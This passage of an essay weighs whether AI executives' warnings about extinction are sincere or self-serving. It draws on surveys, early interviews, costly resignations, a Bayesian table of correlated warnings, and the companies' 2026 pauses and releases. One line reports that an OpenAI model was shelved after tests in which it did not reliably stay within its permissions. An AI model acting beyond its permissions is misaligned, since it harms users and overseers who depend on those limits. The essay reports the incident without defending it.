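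The people who answer such surveys also tend to be less established than those who don't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 survey averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for a random sample of non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a similar difference in citations in a 2019 survey, and respondents were also more likely to work in universities. The bias toward universities suits Alexander's purpose, since he needs people who don't work for the companies.

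The 2016 survey is the most useful one against the pretext charge. According to AI Impacts, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in 2023. OpenAI was then a new non-profit with no product to sell, and Anthropic did not exist, so neither company's marketing can have created the worry. The companies may have increased it later, because the median for extinction or disempowerment doubled between 2023 and 2024, when their executives were warning about AI and their models were improving quickly.

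Alexander would need to compare outsiders with insiders to show that they are "just as concerned", and the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from frontier developers for that. In 2023 the medians for industry and academia were both at least 5 per cent, but "industry" includes many firms that would gain nothing if people feared large models.

The survey also gives little support to the companies' later proposals. In December 2024, 34 per cent of respondents preferred faster progress over the next five years, 29 per cent the current pace, and 34 per cent slower progress. Far more expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46 per cent). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that by October 2026 almost 40 per cent of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews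 poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems. That sample is too small to show that opinion had changed.

Alexander is less careful when he cites individuals. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned. He also lists Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit. By November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) was describing Christiano as a member of OpenAI's board, so he is no longer a good example of an outsider. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This invites readers to explain LeCun's opinion by his interests, which is the kind of inference Alexander rejects when critics make it about Amodei.

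### What the leaders said before they had companies

For his second argument, Alexander cites a conversation on 27 October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others. MIRI published a 62-page transcript in January 2014, almost two years before OpenAI existed, so nobody can have written it to help an AI company. The transcript is good evidence that Amodei took the subject seriously when it could do little for his career. But Alexander goes too far in saying that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" back then, because discussing strategy is different from asking Congress for binding rules.

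Amodei's interview of 21 July 2017 is closer to his present position. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI. He said the safety team there consisted of him and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety to be first, and hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate.

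This is recognisably the idea behind "We Must Pace the Frontier", which critics called a plan for a cartel of leading companies. But in 2017 OpenAI was well behind Google, so an agreement to slow down would have helped it catch up. In 2026 such an agreement might help Anthropic stay ahead. A determined critic can find a selfish motive in both years, but not the same one. It is simpler to suppose that Amodei has held roughly the same view throughout.

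The other leaders' motives need to be judged on separate evidence. Alexander quotes the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Hedley's story supports Alexander's view of Amodei, but it makes Brockman's November 2026 call for limits on AI look less like a lifelong conviction.

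Sam Altman's record is ambiguous, because his warning came before OpenAI but also became one of his reasons for starting it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Elon Musk in an email that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

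A motive cannot explain a belief that came before it, as with Jaan Tallinn's early donations. But a person who honestly feared AI in 2013 could exploit the same fear in 2026, so the early statements are much stronger evidence against the accusation that Amodei invented the danger than against the accusation that he uses it.

### Whether a plot would have paid

Alexander's third argument is weaker in principle, because people sometimes make foolish plans. But it raises the right question, which is whether the warnings brought the companies the benefits the plots were supposed to bring.

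He says the cynics see the warnings as a conspiracy to boost the companies' stocks. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when he wrote, but it went public a month later, and a company preparing to go public cares what investors think. It is doubtful that investors pay more for a company that asks the government to restrict its main product, and nobody has shown that they did.

At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents that autumn, every senator seemed to want tougher liability for developers and new legislation soon, according to an observer quoted in the newsletter thezvi. One senator asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have led to a hearing anyway, but a company that only wanted protection from small rivals would be taking a large political risk by encouraging legislators to think this way.

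The newsletter also argues that companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would make no sense if the talk were marketing. Interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research fit this claim. The first 12 people whose interviews it published were all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but only one had worked at Anthropic, and he had left, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. However, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and a company could advertise danger in general while silencing employees who call it reckless. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, has also spoken publicly about extinction, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10%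 chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This counts against the claim that the warnings are hype, because advertisers would be expected to sound more alarmed in public than in private. However, outsiders have only his word for the private conversations.

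One commercial motive, recruitment, survives most of these objections. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who belongs to OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction arguments as science fiction. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says the laboratories find them tempting because they help to recruit "certain types of folks". Talented researchers can choose between employers, and some will prefer work on which the future of humanity seems to depend. A company could benefit from this without a new law or any customers. But the same belief also drives people away. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google that autumn because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast.

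### What people gave up to warn

A resignation can be stronger evidence than a speech because the person gives something up. It is a costly signal of sincerity if an insincere person would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. Suppose someone would give up a valuable job to warn about AI with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.06 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 10. By the odds formula given earlier, a hearer who starts with a probability of 0.2 that the risk is real has odds of 0.25, which rise to 2.5, or a probability of about 0.71. A warning from a disinterested person who gave up nothing raised the probability only to 0.5.

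Kokotajlo's case is the clearest. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him 2 million dollars in equity, according to Alexander. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity after the terms became public that May, so he seems to have risked the money without losing it. How strongly his refusal suggests he was sincere depends on what he expected at the time, and he could not have counted on OpenAI backing down.

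How much money Coxon gave up is less certain. Alexander says that he likely gave up millions of dollars in equity. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months at most, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. That means he gave up shares he would have earned by staying, and their value is not publicly known. The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Even so, if Anthropic paid a researcher 1 million dollars a year in salary and shares and a non-profit paid 200,000, a researcher who made that move would lose 800,000 a year.

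Hinton probably gave up the least money relative to his means. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023, and he mentioned his age as one reason for going. He and two students had sold their company to Google for 44 million dollars a decade earlier. His departure still matters because it ended his financial duty to protect Google's reputation, and he used that freedom to criticise the technology that had made him famous.

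### Sincere people who may be wrong

Two days after Coxon resigned, Karpf wrote that the people giving these warnings "do believe what they are saying", but that this was no reason for anyone else to believe them. He described practically the whole AI safety community as part of the rationalist community, in which people's careers, fortunes and romantic attachments are intertwined. He thought they had talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

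The example of the costly signal shows what he disputes. The figure of 0.06 is the chance that a researcher comes to believe in an unreal danger, multiplied by the chance that a believer then gives up a job to warn of it. If the second chance is 0.8, the first is only about one in 13. Suppose instead that half of researchers would come to believe in the danger because their friends and colleagues all do. The probability of a sincere but false warning is then 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.5, and the hearer should move only from 0.2 to about 0.27.

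Karpf is right that sincerity settles little, but he needs evidence that this community is as prone to error as he thinks, and calling it a cult isn't evidence. Its record of predictions would be better evidence. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that the public, AI experts and forecasters with good records had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he comes from the community he is defending, and he chose which forecasts to score. His result makes it harder to dismiss what insiders say about the speed of progress, but it has much less bearing on whether the resulting systems will kill anyone.

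Shared beliefs also affect how much evidence several warnings provide together. Mother Jones calls the people who worry about extinction "a small world". The alarmed experts it quotes include Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who are married to each other. Suppose such a circle has a 10 per cent chance of persuading itself of an unreal danger. If it does, each member warns with probability 0.6. Otherwise, nobody in it gives a false warning. Each member's chance of a false warning is still 0.06. But once one member has warned, a second warning adds no evidence, because it is equally likely whether the danger is real or the whole circle is mistaken.

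The table gives the hearer's probability after several such warnings, starting from 0.2. The middle column assumes that half of each member's false warnings come from the shared mistake and half from private mistakes.

| Number of warnings | Independent speakers | One circle, mistakes half shared | One circle, mistakes fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
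| 3 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Alexander says that dozens of others have left AI companies to warn about the dangers. If most of them belong to one circle, their warnings add less evidence than the same number of independent warnings would. Evidence from outside the circle is worth more, which makes the AI Impacts survey important despite its low response rate. Supporters of a slowdown have come from other backgrounds too. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with 21 signatories of the 2023 pause letter, out of 143 emailed. The 21 included retired academics, law professors and chief executives from five continents. People who agree to an interview are unlikely to be typical, but these could hardly be described as one group of friends. The same reasoning applies to sceptics, so several investors who deny the danger on the same podcast shouldn't be counted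 as independent witnesses.

### What the companies did

The companies' conduct supports the critics' case better than their history does. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September 2026. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, nine days earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. TechRadar's complaint still held at the end of the month, when no company had named a model it was delaying under Amodei's proposal.

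Anthropic had also withdrawn a promise, made in its 2023 safety policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument for a law that binds every company. But the pledge mattered because keeping it could have become expensive. Anthropic dropped it when its revenue was growing very fast, and a reader may fairly conclude that competition limits what the company will do about its fears on its own.

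Against this, the companies did stop some of their work that summer and autumn:

- In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.
- In September OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models, as described earlier.
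- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

These decisions are a greater sacrifice than writing an essay. However, they came after accidents or failed tests, and a company unconcerned about human extinction would also hesitate to sell an agent that might break into its customers' systems. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies take some dangers seriously, but they reveal little about whether executives fear for humanity.

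Delaying a model that works and would sell is more informative about a company's motives. The closest example is Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is harder to interpret. It let four METR researchers spend 11 weeks inside the company, and on 5 November METR reported that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. This acceleration is one of the main reasons for wanting a slower pace. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. Either fear of spreading the acceleration or a wish to protect its lead could explain the redactions. In both cases outsiders must take the crucial evidence on trust, so Anthropic's interests remain relevant to how far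 they believe it.

### Rules that suit the people who ask for them

Karpf thinks each of the leading executives has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his own company building superintelligence first. Someone who believes this can honestly want rules that help the company. For example, an engineer who thinks her employer has the best safeguards will naturally propose them as the standard for everyone. Her company already complies, so only its rivals would have to change. The rule may be badly designed even if she is sincere.

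Karpf expected such people to prefer self-regulation, or agreements that industry leaders reach and governments then enforce. That description doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules the day before he wrote, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt with no exception for wise companies. But Karpf's description is close to Amodei's request that the government help competitors discuss their pace.

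Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. When applied to a proposed rule, that suspicion is most useful if it leads people to work out whom the rule would burden. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have spared the company from following many different sets of state rules. But Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build the next one would most burden the companies that depend most on AI for their research, and METR's report suggests that Anthropic is one of them.
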